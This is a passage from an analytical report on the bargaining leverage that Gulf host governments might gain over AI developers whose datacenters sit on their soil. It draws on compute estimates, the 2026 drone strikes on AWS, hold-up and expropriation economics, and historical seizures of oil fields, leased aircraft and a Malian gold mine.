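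A developer with other projects under way could replace a lost datacenter with the next site due to open, instead of waiting for a new one. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI has contracted for 457 megawatts from a single supplier over six years, more than twice the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that it has also leased a planned 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio for 20 years. OpenAI presumably already had plans for all of this capacity, so using it to replace Abu Dhabi would mean giving up something else.

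### The Gulf's share of compute

OpenAI's capacity has roughly tripled each year, reaching 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending again in 2026, to about $50 billion. If capacity tripled too, it would reach about 5.7 gigawatts by the end of the year. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would be 3.5 percent of that, even if OpenAI used every chip. At that rate, OpenAI would add over 300 megawatts a month on average, so losing all 200 would set it back by less than three weeks.

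The site's share of world compute is easier to estimate by counting chips. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an older chip. It counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s and puts the GB200's power use at 2.09 kilowatts, excluding the building's cooling. If all 200 megawatts went to computing, the site would hold about 95,700 GB200s (200,000 ÷ 2.09), equal to roughly 242,000 H100s. If a fifth of the power went to cooling and other uses, it would hold the equivalent of about 194,000 H100s.

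Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts world AI compute at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s now, so the first phase would make up about 1.2 percent of it. Comparing power use gives a roughly similar share. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide draw of AI compute at tens of gigawatts, and the first phase's 200 megawatts would be 1 percent of 20 gigawatts.

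| Capacity | Share of OpenAI's compute | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, at the end of 2026 | 3.5 percent (0.2 ÷ 5.7 GW) | 1.2 percent (242,000 ÷ 20 million) |
| Stargate UAE's full 1 GW, if it were running at the same date | 18 percent (1 ÷ 5.7 GW) | 6 percent (1.21 ÷ 20 million) |
| The whole 5 GW campus, if finished by 2030 | Unknown | At most 5 percent (5 ÷ 100 GW) |
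| The campus plus Humain's 1.9 GW target for 2030 | Unknown | At most 7 percent (6.9 ÷ 100 GW) |

The last two rows use Epoch AI's forecast, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, that AI datacenters will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The second row overstates Stargate UAE's importance, because the rest of the world will keep building datacenters while G42 builds this one. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gave a world total of just over 15 million H100 equivalents.

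The UAE and Saudi Arabia are still some way from even the single-digit share that Phillips-Robins and colleagues think would matter. The UAE would reach 5 percent only if it finished the whole campus roughly on schedule, and officials are now redesigning most of it. Saudi Arabia has even further to go to meet its target. For now, a Gulf shutdown would be expensive and inconvenient for OpenAI but would barely reduce world supply.

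### Losing inference and losing a training run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. With that split, a 5.7-gigawatt fleet would devote 2.85 gigawatts to each. If the Abu Dhabi machines ran only inference, they would handle about 7 percent of OpenAI's total inference.

OpenAI could send those requests to other sites that hold copies of the same models. Users might get slower answers or tighter limits at busy times. If the other sites were full, OpenAI could temporarily take machines away from research, which would delay experiments, but few customers would notice.

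Renting replacement compute might be harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The leading developers probably have less than half of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI could outbid other users for some of the rest. But the market would be tight, and everyone would know why OpenAI needed the compute quickly.

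Some inference can't move abroad because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note, many countries require certain data to stay within their borders. Emirati ministries and banks under such rules couldn't switch to a datacenter in Texas, so a shutdown in Abu Dhabi might do its most lasting damage to the UAE's own institutions.

A large training run is harder to move, because all its chips have to stop together. Developers protect themselves by regularly saving copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. Suppose a 90-day run uses all 200 megawatts and the host stops it on day 60. If the developer has a recent checkpoint in another country and an equally large cluster free, it might lose a day or two. If the only free cluster is half the size, the remaining 30 days of work would take 60 days. If all the checkpoints were in Abu Dhabi, the developer would also have to repeat the first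 60 days, which would cost about $800 million at the model's prices.

The delay could hurt the developer more than the lost computing time. A developer that releases its model two months late may lose customers to a rival, and its researchers also have to wait for a model that would have helped them build the next one. No one can reliably estimate these losses, but they are the main reason a host would rather threaten a training site than an inference site.

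Stargate UAE's 200-megawatt first phase isn't an obvious place for such a run, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 megawatts as large but no longer big enough for frontier training, and 200 is not much better. The full gigawatt site would be a more plausible place. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Many experiments need fewer machines, so a developer can move them more easily.

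### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

The best evidence of what happens when a developer suddenly loses datacenters comes from the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in March 2026. AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate datacenters that can back each other up. Drones directly hit datacenters in two of the UAE region's three zones, and another drone struck near a facility in Bahrain, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*.

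Customers often spread their systems over several zones in case one has a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two of three zones at once defeated those plans. Kahn reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Fortune (2026) contrasts these fairly local outages with earlier AWS software failures, which caused outages around the world.

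AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions and warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Eight weeks later, it still expected repairs to take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services in the UAE were listed as disrupted at the end of April. AWS had also stopped charging customers there while it restored the region, according to heise online's *After drone attack*. AWS was therefore losing revenue as the seller of the compute, and G42 probably would too if it lost its tenants at Stargate UAE.

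*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. The first accounts did not reflect the eventual damage. Drones directly hit two UAE zones, but only one permanently lost its data, while Bahrain, which had reported a near miss, ended up worse off. Six months after the strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment and had no date for full service.

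By then, most customers had restarted in other regions by restoring backups or copying data from machines that still worked. Customers who had kept their only copy in a damaged building fared far worse. Haranas puts AWS's revenue at $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record annual rate of $169 billion, although two of its regions were badly damaged throughout the quarter. A company that size can lose a Gulf site without much effect on its accounts, which limits what a host could demand in return for not closing one.

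The strikes hit ordinary cloud datacenters, not giant AI clusters, so they are better evidence about losing inference than about losing a training run. AWS does host some AI work that has few substitutes. Kahn notes that the American military was using Anthropic's Claude through AWS for some intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted that use.

### How a host's shutdown would differ from an attack

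An orderly shutdown would do less long-term harm than an attack like the drone strikes, because it would leave the machines and the data intact, and the site could be running again within days of a deal.

The first week of a dispute with the host could still be worse than the first week after the strikes. After the strikes, AWS had the authorities' help and could send in its engineers, and its customers could still copy files from the machines that worked. In a dispute, police might keep the engineers out. If the government closed the network links before cutting the power, customers could copy nothing out, even if every disk were intact. If the halls had separate power lines, the host could also switch off one company's halls and leave its own ministries online.

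Iran gave AWS no deadline to comply, but a government that wants concessions has to make its demand before it acts, or at least before the damage becomes permanent. A developer that takes the warning seriously can copy its checkpoints and customer data to another country and look for spare machines. By the time the host cut the power, the developer might have little left to lose there except the computing capacity. A host could prevent this by cutting the network links without notice and negotiating afterwards, but it would then be starting the dispute without knowing whether a threat would have been enough.

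## When would a threat to seize or shut down a datacenter be believed?

A host loses little by threatening a developer if the developer gives in. If the developer refuses, the host has to carry out the threat or back down. A sensible developer would believe the threat only if carrying it out at that point seemed better for the host than backing down. Economists worked out most of the relevant theory with printing presses, mines and factories in mind. Much of it applies to datacenters, though AI chips lose their value much faster than mines do.

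### Hold-up at a finished site

A hold-up is a demand for better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot withdraw. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 toward the purchase price. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so once the press is in place, the publisher can cut his offer to slightly above that and the owner will accept. With no second customer nearby, the publisher could go down to about $2,500, where the owner would do as well to move the press elsewhere.

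The publisher's power comes from the gap between what the press earns where it is and what it could earn elsewhere. For AI chips this gap ought to be small, since a chip computes as well in Texas as in Abu Dhabi. The host can widen it by refusing to let the chips leave, although, unlike a mine, they would be kept in place only by the host's orders. In the Ostrian example, that refusal raised the most the companies would pay to stay from 30 to 60.

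Klein and colleagues note that the press owner can do the same to the publisher by threatening to pull out the press. They consider the threat credible, even though carrying it out would break the contract and a court might forbid it, because a short interruption is expensive for a newspaper. A developer that sued a host over a shutdown and won two years later could be in a similar position. The paper uses the same reasoning to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A newspaper can't wait, whereas a book publisher plans further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country. A developer with spare machines at other sites resembles the book publisher, but one halfway through a training run that fits at only one site looks more like the newspaper.

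At Stargate UAE, the hold-up could also come from OpenAI. G42 is paying for the cluster, so OpenAI could ask for a lower rent once the machines are running, if its contract allows it.

Two firms with this problem can merge, write a contract that a court will enforce, or rely on the fear of losing future business. A company can't merge with a country, and courts have trouble enforcing contracts against governments, so the company has to rely mainly on the government's fear of losing future business.

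### What a shutdown threat is worth

All the numbers in this example are invented. A shutdown costs the developer L = $1.0 billion a month. It costs the host H = $0.2 billion a month in lost rent and electricity sales. Avoiding it is therefore worth $1.2 billion a month to the two of them together. If they split that gain equally, each ends up $0.6 billion better off than it would be during a shutdown. The host would have lost 0.2, so it finishes 0.4 ahead, and that $0.4 billion a month comes from the developer. The general formula is

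−H + (L + H)/2 = (L − H)/2.

Suppose the United States would respond to a shutdown by stopping chip deliveries, which would cost the host another $1.0 billion a month. H rises to $1.2 billion, and the formula gives (1.0 − 1.2)/2, or −$0.1 billion. A breakdown would now hurt the host more than the developer, so the developer would have the leverage and could ask for better terms worth $0.1 billion a month.

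These results change quickly with the inputs. If the developer could find replacement machines that cut its loss to $0.5 billion, the host that faces no embargo would get $0.15 billion instead of $0.4 billion. If an embargo's lost chip sales added $0.3 billion to the American side's losses, L would be $1.3 billion against an H of $1.2 billion, and the host facing an embargo would again come out slightly ahead. Treating the American side as one party is also a simplification. A host that wanted a change in US policy would be hurting a company to get something from a government, and Washington might not count the company's loss in full.

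The formula also holds only if the host would shut the site down when talks fail. If the developer refused, the host could leave the site running and lose nothing, so it would shut it down only if it expected the developer to give in later. If a month's shutdown lost the host $0.2 billion (H) but won it $0.4 billion a month afterwards, it would pay for itself in two weeks, and a developer might well believe the threat. With H at $1.2 billion, the host would lose that amount in the first month with no later payment to expect, so the developer could dismiss the threat.

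Paying the host makes sense for a developer only if the host won't soon demand more. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished credible threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry, from credible commitments, which trading partners use to reassure each other. A host that wants money needs both, because the developer has to believe that the site will close if the developer refuses and stay open if the developer pays. A government that has just threatened to close the site will have trouble convincing the developer that payment will keep it open.

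### Seizure and the value of future cooperation

Seizing a datacenter gives the host machines to use, while shutting it down brings no direct benefit. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall (1990) modelled a host's choice between taking all the current output and waiting for more from later investment. In each period, a foreign company invests, the project produces output, and the host either shares it as agreed or keeps it all. No court can stop the host from keeping it all, but if it does, the company never invests there again.

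Such a deal has to be self-enforcing, which means that the host must always gain at least as much by honouring it as by breaking it. For a host that cares only about average returns, the condition is

t + αV ≥ D.

Here t is what the host receives this year, and V is the value next year of everything it expects to receive from then on. The discount factor α is what a dollar next year is worth today. D is what the host would get by seizing the datacenter.

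These numbers are again invented. Seized machines would yield the host $6 billion in the first year and 40 percent less each year after, as they break down and fall behind newer chips. Cooperation brings the host $2 billion a year in rent, taxes and power sales. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second year's $3.6 billion from seized machines is worth $3.24 billion today, and the total over all years is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about $13 billion. Receiving $2 billion a year forever is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $20 billion. The host therefore gains more by leaving the machines alone, and a developer who knew these figures could ignore a threat of seizure.

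Whether seizure pays depends heavily on the host's share of the proceeds. If the host received $1 billion a year instead of $2 billion, cooperation would be worth only $10 billion to it, and seizure would be more profitable. The break-even point is about $1.3 billion a year. A developer that bargains the host down to a very low rent therefore makes its own machines less safe from seizure.

### What happens when the host expects to be cut off

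If the host instead expects cooperation to end after three more payments, those payments are worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62, or about $5.4 billion. The machines are worth $13 billion, so the host gains more by seizing them. The site and the chips are the same as before, but the host now expects to lose its supply of new chips however well it behaves. The supplier can therefore no longer punish a seizure by cutting off that supply, which makes the host's threat credible.

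The host could prefer to seize the datacenter even if the payments weren't certain to end. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that they would stop for good, cooperation would be worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about $10.5 billion, which is less than the host would gain by seizing. In this example, a yearly chance of about 6 percent is enough to make seizure the better choice, and that is fairly small for an arrangement that depends on American export policy.

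For the same reason, an embargo would stop working as leverage in the shutdown example if Washington halted chip deliveries first and the host believed they would never resume whatever it did. The embargo raised H from $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion only because the host would otherwise have kept receiving chips. Now the host would lose that extra $1.0 billion whether or not it shut down the datacenter, so H would fall back to $0.2 billion and the host could again hope for $0.4 billion a month.

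Thomas and Worrall write that with a known final period the host "would certainly expropriate". The company would foresee this and wouldn't invest in that period, which would make the period before it the last one, and by the same reasoning it wouldn't invest in any earlier period either. Real suppliers and hosts are rarely so sure of the final date, but the argument suggests that seizure is most tempting just after what the host takes to be the final shipment. If the host expects two more years of deliveries that keep the machines up to date, it does best to collect $2 billion this year and next and seize in the third year, for a total worth about $14.4 billion today. If the last delivery has already arrived, waiting one more year cuts the value of seizing from $13 billion to about $9 billion, even counting that year's payment. G42's freedom to buy chips without export licences lasts only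 until 2027, so Abu Dhabi's temptation to seize would depend a good deal on whether it expected something to replace that freedom.

A footnote to the same paper describes how Sri Lanka nationalised the oil and petrol distribution facilities of three American companies in 1962. The United States suspended aid in 1963, under a law that required this when a government failed to meet its obligations to American owners within six months. Sri Lanka then nationalised virtually all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities because it had, in the paper's words, "nothing further to lose". The case shows that a penalty already in force may not deter further seizures, though it doesn't prove that the sanction caused the second nationalisation, since the government may have wanted those facilities anyway.

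A penalty can also fail if the host expects the supplier to waive it. After a seizure, both sides lose by refusing to trade, so both have a reason to make a new deal. Thomas and Worrall therefore also study agreements in which the two sides would not want to renegotiate the threatened punishment. In their simplest example, permanent exclusion can support the efficient level of investment if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Under the stricter requirement, the discount factor must be at least about 0.71, so the host has to be more patient.

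In the invented datacenter example, if the supplier stayed away for five years and then resumed business at $2 billion a year, seizure would be worth about $25 billion to the host, compared with $20 billion for uninterrupted cooperation. The ban would have to last a little over ten years to deter the host. Washington would therefore need to appear dependable before a seizure and willing to maintain a ban for a decade afterwards, which would be difficult for a government whose policy changes with elections.

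### Stages and hostages

The remedy in Thomas and Worrall's model is to start small and pay the host late. Postponing a payment, with enough added to make up for the wait, doesn't change what the deal is worth to the host today, but it leaves the host with more to lose later. For example, the $20 billion deal could pay nothing for two years and larger amounts afterwards. By the third year the remaining payments would be worth 20 ÷ 0.81, or about $24.7 billion, so the host would not seize the machines even if there were more of them on its soil. In the model, investment rises over time and never falls. The host's expected returns also rise, while the company's decline.

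Builders have finished only 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, or 4 percent, so the UAE could gain far more from the remaining 4.8 gigawatts than from seizing what is already there. That should restrain it for as long as it expects the rest to be built, whether or not anyone staged the construction for this purpose.

Companies have deliberately built projects in stages. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government brought in a new energy programme. It later resumed the project in six stages, and an executive said the company wanted to make sure "the incentives are still there". Chemical companies also built in stages, even when one large plant would have been cheaper, so that they had something new to offer when host governments pressed them.

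Building in stages would be harder for training than for inference. Inference capacity is useful in small amounts, but a developer has to put a large training cluster at risk before getting much benefit from it. There also always has to be another stage, because after the final shipment the host no longer risks losing future shipments by seizing the datacenter.

Another remedy is for each side to put something of its own at risk. Williamson (1985) gives roughly this example in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. A firm makes a product for 1 and sells it for 2. Demand weakens until the product is worth only 1.9 to the buyer, who refuses delivery to save 0.1, although this costs the seller 1. If each firm also supplied the other on the same terms, and cancelling one set of orders cancelled the other, each would lose 0.9 by cancelling, so they would keep trading. Each firm has built equipment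 that depends on the other's orders, but neither has handed anything over. Emirati investments in the United States could work in a similar way if Washington could freeze them after a seizure.

The holder of a hostage may find a pretext to keep it. Williamson advises a king who cherishes two daughters equally to offer the ugly one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. The equivalent for a datacenter would be machines that the developer badly needs but the host could hardly use. If the host expects only three more payments, seizure stops being worthwhile when the machines would yield less than about $2.5 billion in the first year, rather than $6 billion. Making the machines useless to the host would not protect the developer against a shutdown, though, because the developer would lose just as much when the power went off.

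### Does the obsolescing bargain fit AI chips?

Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies, argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a foreign investor's bargaining power declines after it has invested. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. At first the company can choose among several countries, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the company has invested, the host can hold its assets hostage. Local firms also learn the business, so the host needs the foreign company less. The host then asks for more, perhaps starting with higher taxes and, in the extreme case, taking everything. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, offer the hold-up problem as an explanation.

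Vernon's argument fits oil and mining best. A seized oil well may produce for decades, but a datacenter's yield falls as its chips age. The table keeps the invented datacenter's first-year yield at $6 billion and the value of lasting cooperation at $20 billion, and changes only how fast the yield falls.

| Yearly fall in yield after seizure | Value of seizing | Better choice for the host |
|---|---|---|
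| 5 percent | $41.4 billion | Seize |
| 20 percent | $21.4 billion | Seize |
| 40 percent | $13.0 billion | Cooperate |
| 60 percent | $9.4 billion | Cooperate |

The 5 percent row is closer to an oil well. Seizing it would leave the host better off even if the host could otherwise count on cooperation forever, because the foreign company has little left to withhold. A datacenter's owner or chip supplier, by contrast, can withhold the next generation of machines. In this example, seizure breaks even at a fall of about 22 percent a year.

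Whether real AI chips lose value that fast is uncertain. Operators replace them every three to six years, but a host cares about how much they earn in the meantime, and old chips could keep earning well if demand for AI continues to exceed supply. Machines that yielded a steady $6 billion a year for three years and then nothing would be worth about $16 billion to the host, which is less than it would gain by cooperating, so it would cooperate. A fourth steady year would raise the total to $20.6 billion, slightly more than the value of cooperation, and the host would then do better to seize the machines.

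Evidence from other industries suggests that changing technology protects investors. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He did not find the built-in decline in company power that other researchers had found in mining and oil. He concluded that where technology kept changing and production spanned many countries, the company's bargaining power would decline very slowly and might even grow. Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico that found the government was strongest when the carmakers entered. The carmakers' position improved later, when they had close ties to local suppliers and further technology to offer.

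These findings are encouraging for chip suppliers but not conclusive. Kobrin measured bargaining success by how much of the subsidiary the foreign company owned, which is a poor guide to bargaining power at a campus where G42 pays for the construction and may own many of the chips. A carmaker also brings the whole business with it, while a datacenter combines parts that age at different speeds. The land, the substation and the cooling plant last for many years, and Emirati engineers can learn to run the site, so the bargain over these parts may well obsolesce as Vernon expected. The UAE can't learn to make Nvidia's chips in the same way, so the American side's lasting power belongs mostly to the chip supplier and the government that licenses exports, and less to the developer renting the machines. That power would shrink if the UAE could buy good enough chips from China.

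*Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that Vernon's model is outdated for a different reason, which is that investment agreements now protect companies from governments that want to reopen a contract. Thomas and Worrall assumed that such protection wouldn't work, since even a binding award can't make a host pay more compensation than it is willing to.

### If the next few years decide everything

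The reassuring result for chips depends on the host caring about later deliveries. A government might come to believe that whoever has the most compute over the next two or three years will gain a lasting economic or military advantage. It would then care little about deliveries in the following decade, so cutting them off would be a weak punishment.

In the invented example, that belief amounts to a lower discount factor. At 0.8, the machines are worth about $11.5 billion to the host and lasting cooperation only $10 billion, so the host seizes them. Seizure becomes the better choice below about 0.83, not far from the original example's 0.9. A host could seize a site because it wrongly believed that the next two years would settle everything, and the developer would still lose the machines.

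A developer that shared the belief would also pay more to keep its machines running. If a month's shutdown during such a period cost it $5 billion, the equal-split formula would give the host (5.0 − 1.2)/2, or $1.9 billion a month, even under the embargo that reversed the leverage in the earlier example.

A host might not act this way, because a model cut off from its developer falls behind, and the faster AI improves, the sooner this happens. A host that seized the chips would therefore need a current model from somewhere else. Without one, the first-year yield might be well below $6 billion. At a discount factor of 0.8, seizure would pay only if that yield exceeded $5.2 billion.

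The United States could also withhold things other than chips, such as military protection. After the Iranian strikes, an Emirati government that no longer cared about chips due in 2030 would presumably still care about air defence this year. The models leave this out because they cover only one investment and one kind of punishment. American protection could easily be worth more to the UAE than a datacenter, so even a very impatient host might hold back. A host that expected to lose that protection anyway would have less reason to hold back.

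## What happened when governments seized foreign-owned assets, or threatened to?

Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi have both taken over foreign businesses. In the 1970s the Saudi government bought out the four American companies that owned its oil industry. Abu Dhabi bought 60 percent of its oil industry and left the rest to foreign owners. Neither government used force. Other governments have been harsher. Four later disputes, over aircraft, a gold mine, a chipmaker and an air base, give some idea of what a host can do with foreign property it controls.

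### Gulf oil in the 1970s

Aramco, the Arabian American Oil Company, belonged to Exxon, Texaco, Mobil and Chevron. According to IISD, a policy institute based in Canada, the Saudi government bought 25 percent of it in 1973, raised its stake to 60 percent a year later and reached 100 percent in 1980. Saudi Aramco's company history page *1980s* adds that the last purchase took financial effect from 1976.

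Aramco's owners agreed to sell, but they had little choice. Libya had nationalised BP's oilfields in December 1971, and Iraq had taken over its main foreign oil consortium in June 1972. King Faisal of Saudi Arabia had warned them in 1972 not to make him impose a settlement. The first agreement gave the Saudi state a quarter of the company at once and promised it a majority only in the early 1980s. That schedule lasted about a year. Oil rose from $3.29 a barrel in 1973 to $11.58 in 1974, according to The National's *UAE's balanced energy policy will serve it as it embarks on greater transformation* (2021), and the Saudi government saw no reason to wait for its majority.

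Arab News, a Saudi newspaper, contrasts this gradual purchase with the actions of Libya, Iraq and Iran, which it says confiscated American assets without compensation. This slightly overstates the difference, since Libya and Iraq later settled with some of the companies. A buyer that already controls the oilfields also has an advantage in negotiating the price.

Abu Dhabi began in the same way. Oil & Gas Journal's *Abu Dhabi (U.A.E.)* records that the state oil company, ADNOC, acquired 25 percent of the two main producers, one onshore and one offshore, in 1973 and raised its share of both to 60 percent in 1974. It went no further, which The National attributes to the foreign partners' technical and marketing skills. Abu Dhabi's oil industry was also younger than its neighbours', with more risk still ahead, so it could less easily do without those partners.

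### What the oil companies still had to offer

After Abu Dhabi bought a majority stake in its oil from foreign companies, it still sold most of its share to them, since they had customers. In October 1974, when state-owned ADNOC's 60 percent stake was less than a year old, the foreign partners agreed to buy back 80 percent of the state's share for the last quarter of the year. *Abu Dhabi oil deal*, an NZPA-Reuter wire story from the time, gives the amounts as 360,000 barrels a day onshore and 168,000 offshore. The state's whole share was therefore about 660,000 barrels a day, leaving only about 132,000 to sell to other buyers.

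Aramco's American owners also bought large amounts of its oil. Saudi Aramco's *Energy to the World* describes how each owner had to submit a sealed figure for the amount it wanted. The total for 1969 was so high that the man adding up the figures called everyone back to check. A government that expelled these companies would have had to find other buyers for a great deal of oil.

The companies also knew how to run the fields. IISD suggests that an aggressive nationalisation would probably have handed Aramco to Petromin, an unprofitable state company whose projects ran late. Buying Aramco in stages kept its organisation intact while Saudis learned the work. In 1980 Aramco started a professional training programme with 400 employees, and the programme soon took only Saudis. In 1988 the government announced a new state company to take formal control of the industry, as the Los Angeles Times'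 *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role* reported. The state had bought its first shares in Aramco 15 years earlier and the last of them eight years earlier.

In 1962, the year Algeria became independent, its oil industry employed 9 Algerian managers and engineers and 562 foreign ones. By 1971, when the government took 51 percent of the French oil companies there, the industry had 970 Algerians and 381 foreigners in those jobs. The number of Algerian technicians rose from 370 to more than 9,000 over the same period. A host country that wants to learn a business can evidently do so within a decade, at least when the technology is fairly settled.

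By 2014 Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, had helped run the emirate's onshore fields for four decades. The 75-year-old concession expired that January, and ADNOC became the sole shareholder of the operating company, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Old onshore concession ends in Abu Dhabi* (2014). BP, ExxonMobil, Shell and Total had held 9.5 percent each. ADNOC could have kept everything without expropriating anyone, but it sold new stakes to foreign companies. MEED's *Chinese firm wins stake in Abu Dhabi onshore concession* (2017) reports that China National Petroleum Corporation paid $1.8 billion for 8 percent, on a 40-year term backdated to 2015. ADNOC wanted foreign companies to hold 40 percent again. If it sold the full 40 percent at that price, entry fees alone would have brought in about $9 billion.

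The datacenters differ from the oilfields in their initial ownership. Aramco's American owners had built the business, and the Saudi state had to buy its stake. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is paying for the first phase of the AI campus, so the Emirati side already has much of what the Saudis spent the 1970s acquiring. It still lacks the chip supply and the models, and its engineers can't learn to make either by running the datacenters. Because compute is scarce, it might find other customers more easily than Abu Dhabi could in 1974, but the US government would have a say in which ones.

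### How often governments have expropriated

The best-known counts of expropriation go back to Stephen Kobrin, who counted "acts". Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, quotes his definition of an act as the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Sri Lanka's seizure of 233 tea estates could count as a single act, and so could the seizure of one giant copper company in Chile. The counts therefore measure how often governments expropriated firms, but are a poor guide to how much they took.

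Kennedy counts 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. Twenty-eight of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries carried out 374 of them, or nearly two-thirds. Later researchers extended the record to 1922 through 2006 and found 703 acts in 102 countries. More than half occurred from 1970 to 1976, with the peak in 1974 and 1975, when Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi were raising their stakes to 60 percent. Petroleum accounts for 18 percent of the 703 acts, mining for 12 percent, and infrastructure, perhaps the closest category to a datacenter, for 13 percent.

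The number of expropriation acts fell sharply after 1980. Kobrin, as summarised by Kennedy, gave four reasons. Governments had already nationalised nearly all the mines and oilfields by 1976. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Poor countries had more trained officials, so they could regulate foreign companies without owning them. And after the oil shocks, those countries needed foreign capital. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, agreed with Kobrin and thought expropriation was unlikely to return soon as a source of conflict. Kennedy disagreed. He saw the 1970s seizures as a political revolt against dependence on foreigners, and thought debt and privatisation could provoke another.

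Expropriations increased again from the mid-1990s, though never to the level of the 1970s. Kennedy was right that they would return, but their timing has followed mineral prices, which fits the Saudi experience of 1974 better than his theory about debt. *How Taking from Foreigners Affects Domestic Human Rights* (Johnston, Janz and Mahdavi, 2015) cites a World Bank survey in which 9 percent of executives at multinational companies had experienced expropriation in the previous three years and 37 percent had experienced breach of contract. The paper also finds evidence that seizures reduce later foreign investment. The self-enforcing deals in Thomas and Worrall's model rely on that loss to deter seizure.

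If compute behaves like copper or oil, developers should worry most when chip rents have just jumped, because the host then sees its old terms as a bad deal. A wave of seizures like those of the 1970s is less of a concern. Most of Kennedy's 28 governments had come to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence, and they regarded their predecessors' contracts as worthless, whereas the present rulers of the UAE and Saudi Arabia signed the AI deals themselves. A revolutionary successor might well treat those deals as Iran's revolutionaries treated the Shah's, but that risk comes from political collapse and has little to do with bargaining.

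None of these datasets would include a threat that worked, because an owner who gives in keeps the property. Of the four disputes below, only the one over the air base at Manas involved such a threat. In all four, the outcome depended on whether the host could run the asset alone and on what the owner's side could withhold.

### Russia and the leased aircraft

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts with Russian airlines. On 10 March the Russian government barred the leased planes from leaving the country, and a law signed four days later let airlines put foreign-owned planes on the Russian register. More than 400 aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, stayed in Russia. AerCap, the largest leasing company, had 135 planes with Russian airlines and got 22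 of them back.

Russian airlines already had the pilots, mechanics and airports, so they could keep flying. But they could no longer legally get parts or approved maintenance from Boeing, Airbus and the engine makers. They stripped some planes to repair others and bought parts through intermediaries in third countries. This was expensive and probably made flying less safe, but it kept most of the fleet in the air. The airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and about 111 million again in 2024.

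The leasing companies took years to recover part of their money. In September 2023 AerCap accepted $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 planes and some spare engines. For most of the other planes it had to sue its own insurers, and in June 2025 the High Court in London awarded it more than $1 billion. Russia gained the use of the planes and later paid for some of them, while Western insurers bore much of the loss.

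Europe had cut off the parts before Russia decided to keep the planes, so Europe had already used its best threat, as Washington had with Sri Lanka in 1963. The case also suggests that a host can use sophisticated machines without the maker's help. A host with thousands of identical servers could likewise strip some to repair others, and chips, unlike jet engines, have no moving parts. But chips age much faster than jets, so a host in Russia's position would have less time to profit from them.

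### Mali and Barrick's gold mine

Barrick, a Canadian mining company, owned 80 percent of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold complex in Mali, and the Malian state owned the rest. In 2023 Mali's military government introduced a mining code that gave the state more of the proceeds, which Barrick at first refused to accept. Afronomicslaw's *Barrick Mining Corporation v. Republic of Mali* describes nearly two years of escalation, with disrupted operations, detained employees, seized assets and finally an arbitration case. The government blocked gold shipments in late 2024 and took about three tonnes of gold from the site in January 2025. Barrick stopped work, and in June a Malian court put the mine under a provisional administrator.

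Mali could run the mine to some extent without Barrick. Mining Technology reports that production resumed in October 2025 after more than nine months. This was about four months after the court appointed the administrator, and Barrick had not yet regained control. Gold mining uses equipment and contractors that a government can hire, and many of the people who knew the mine lived in Mali. Barrick could withhold its managers and future investment, and it had the arbitration claim.

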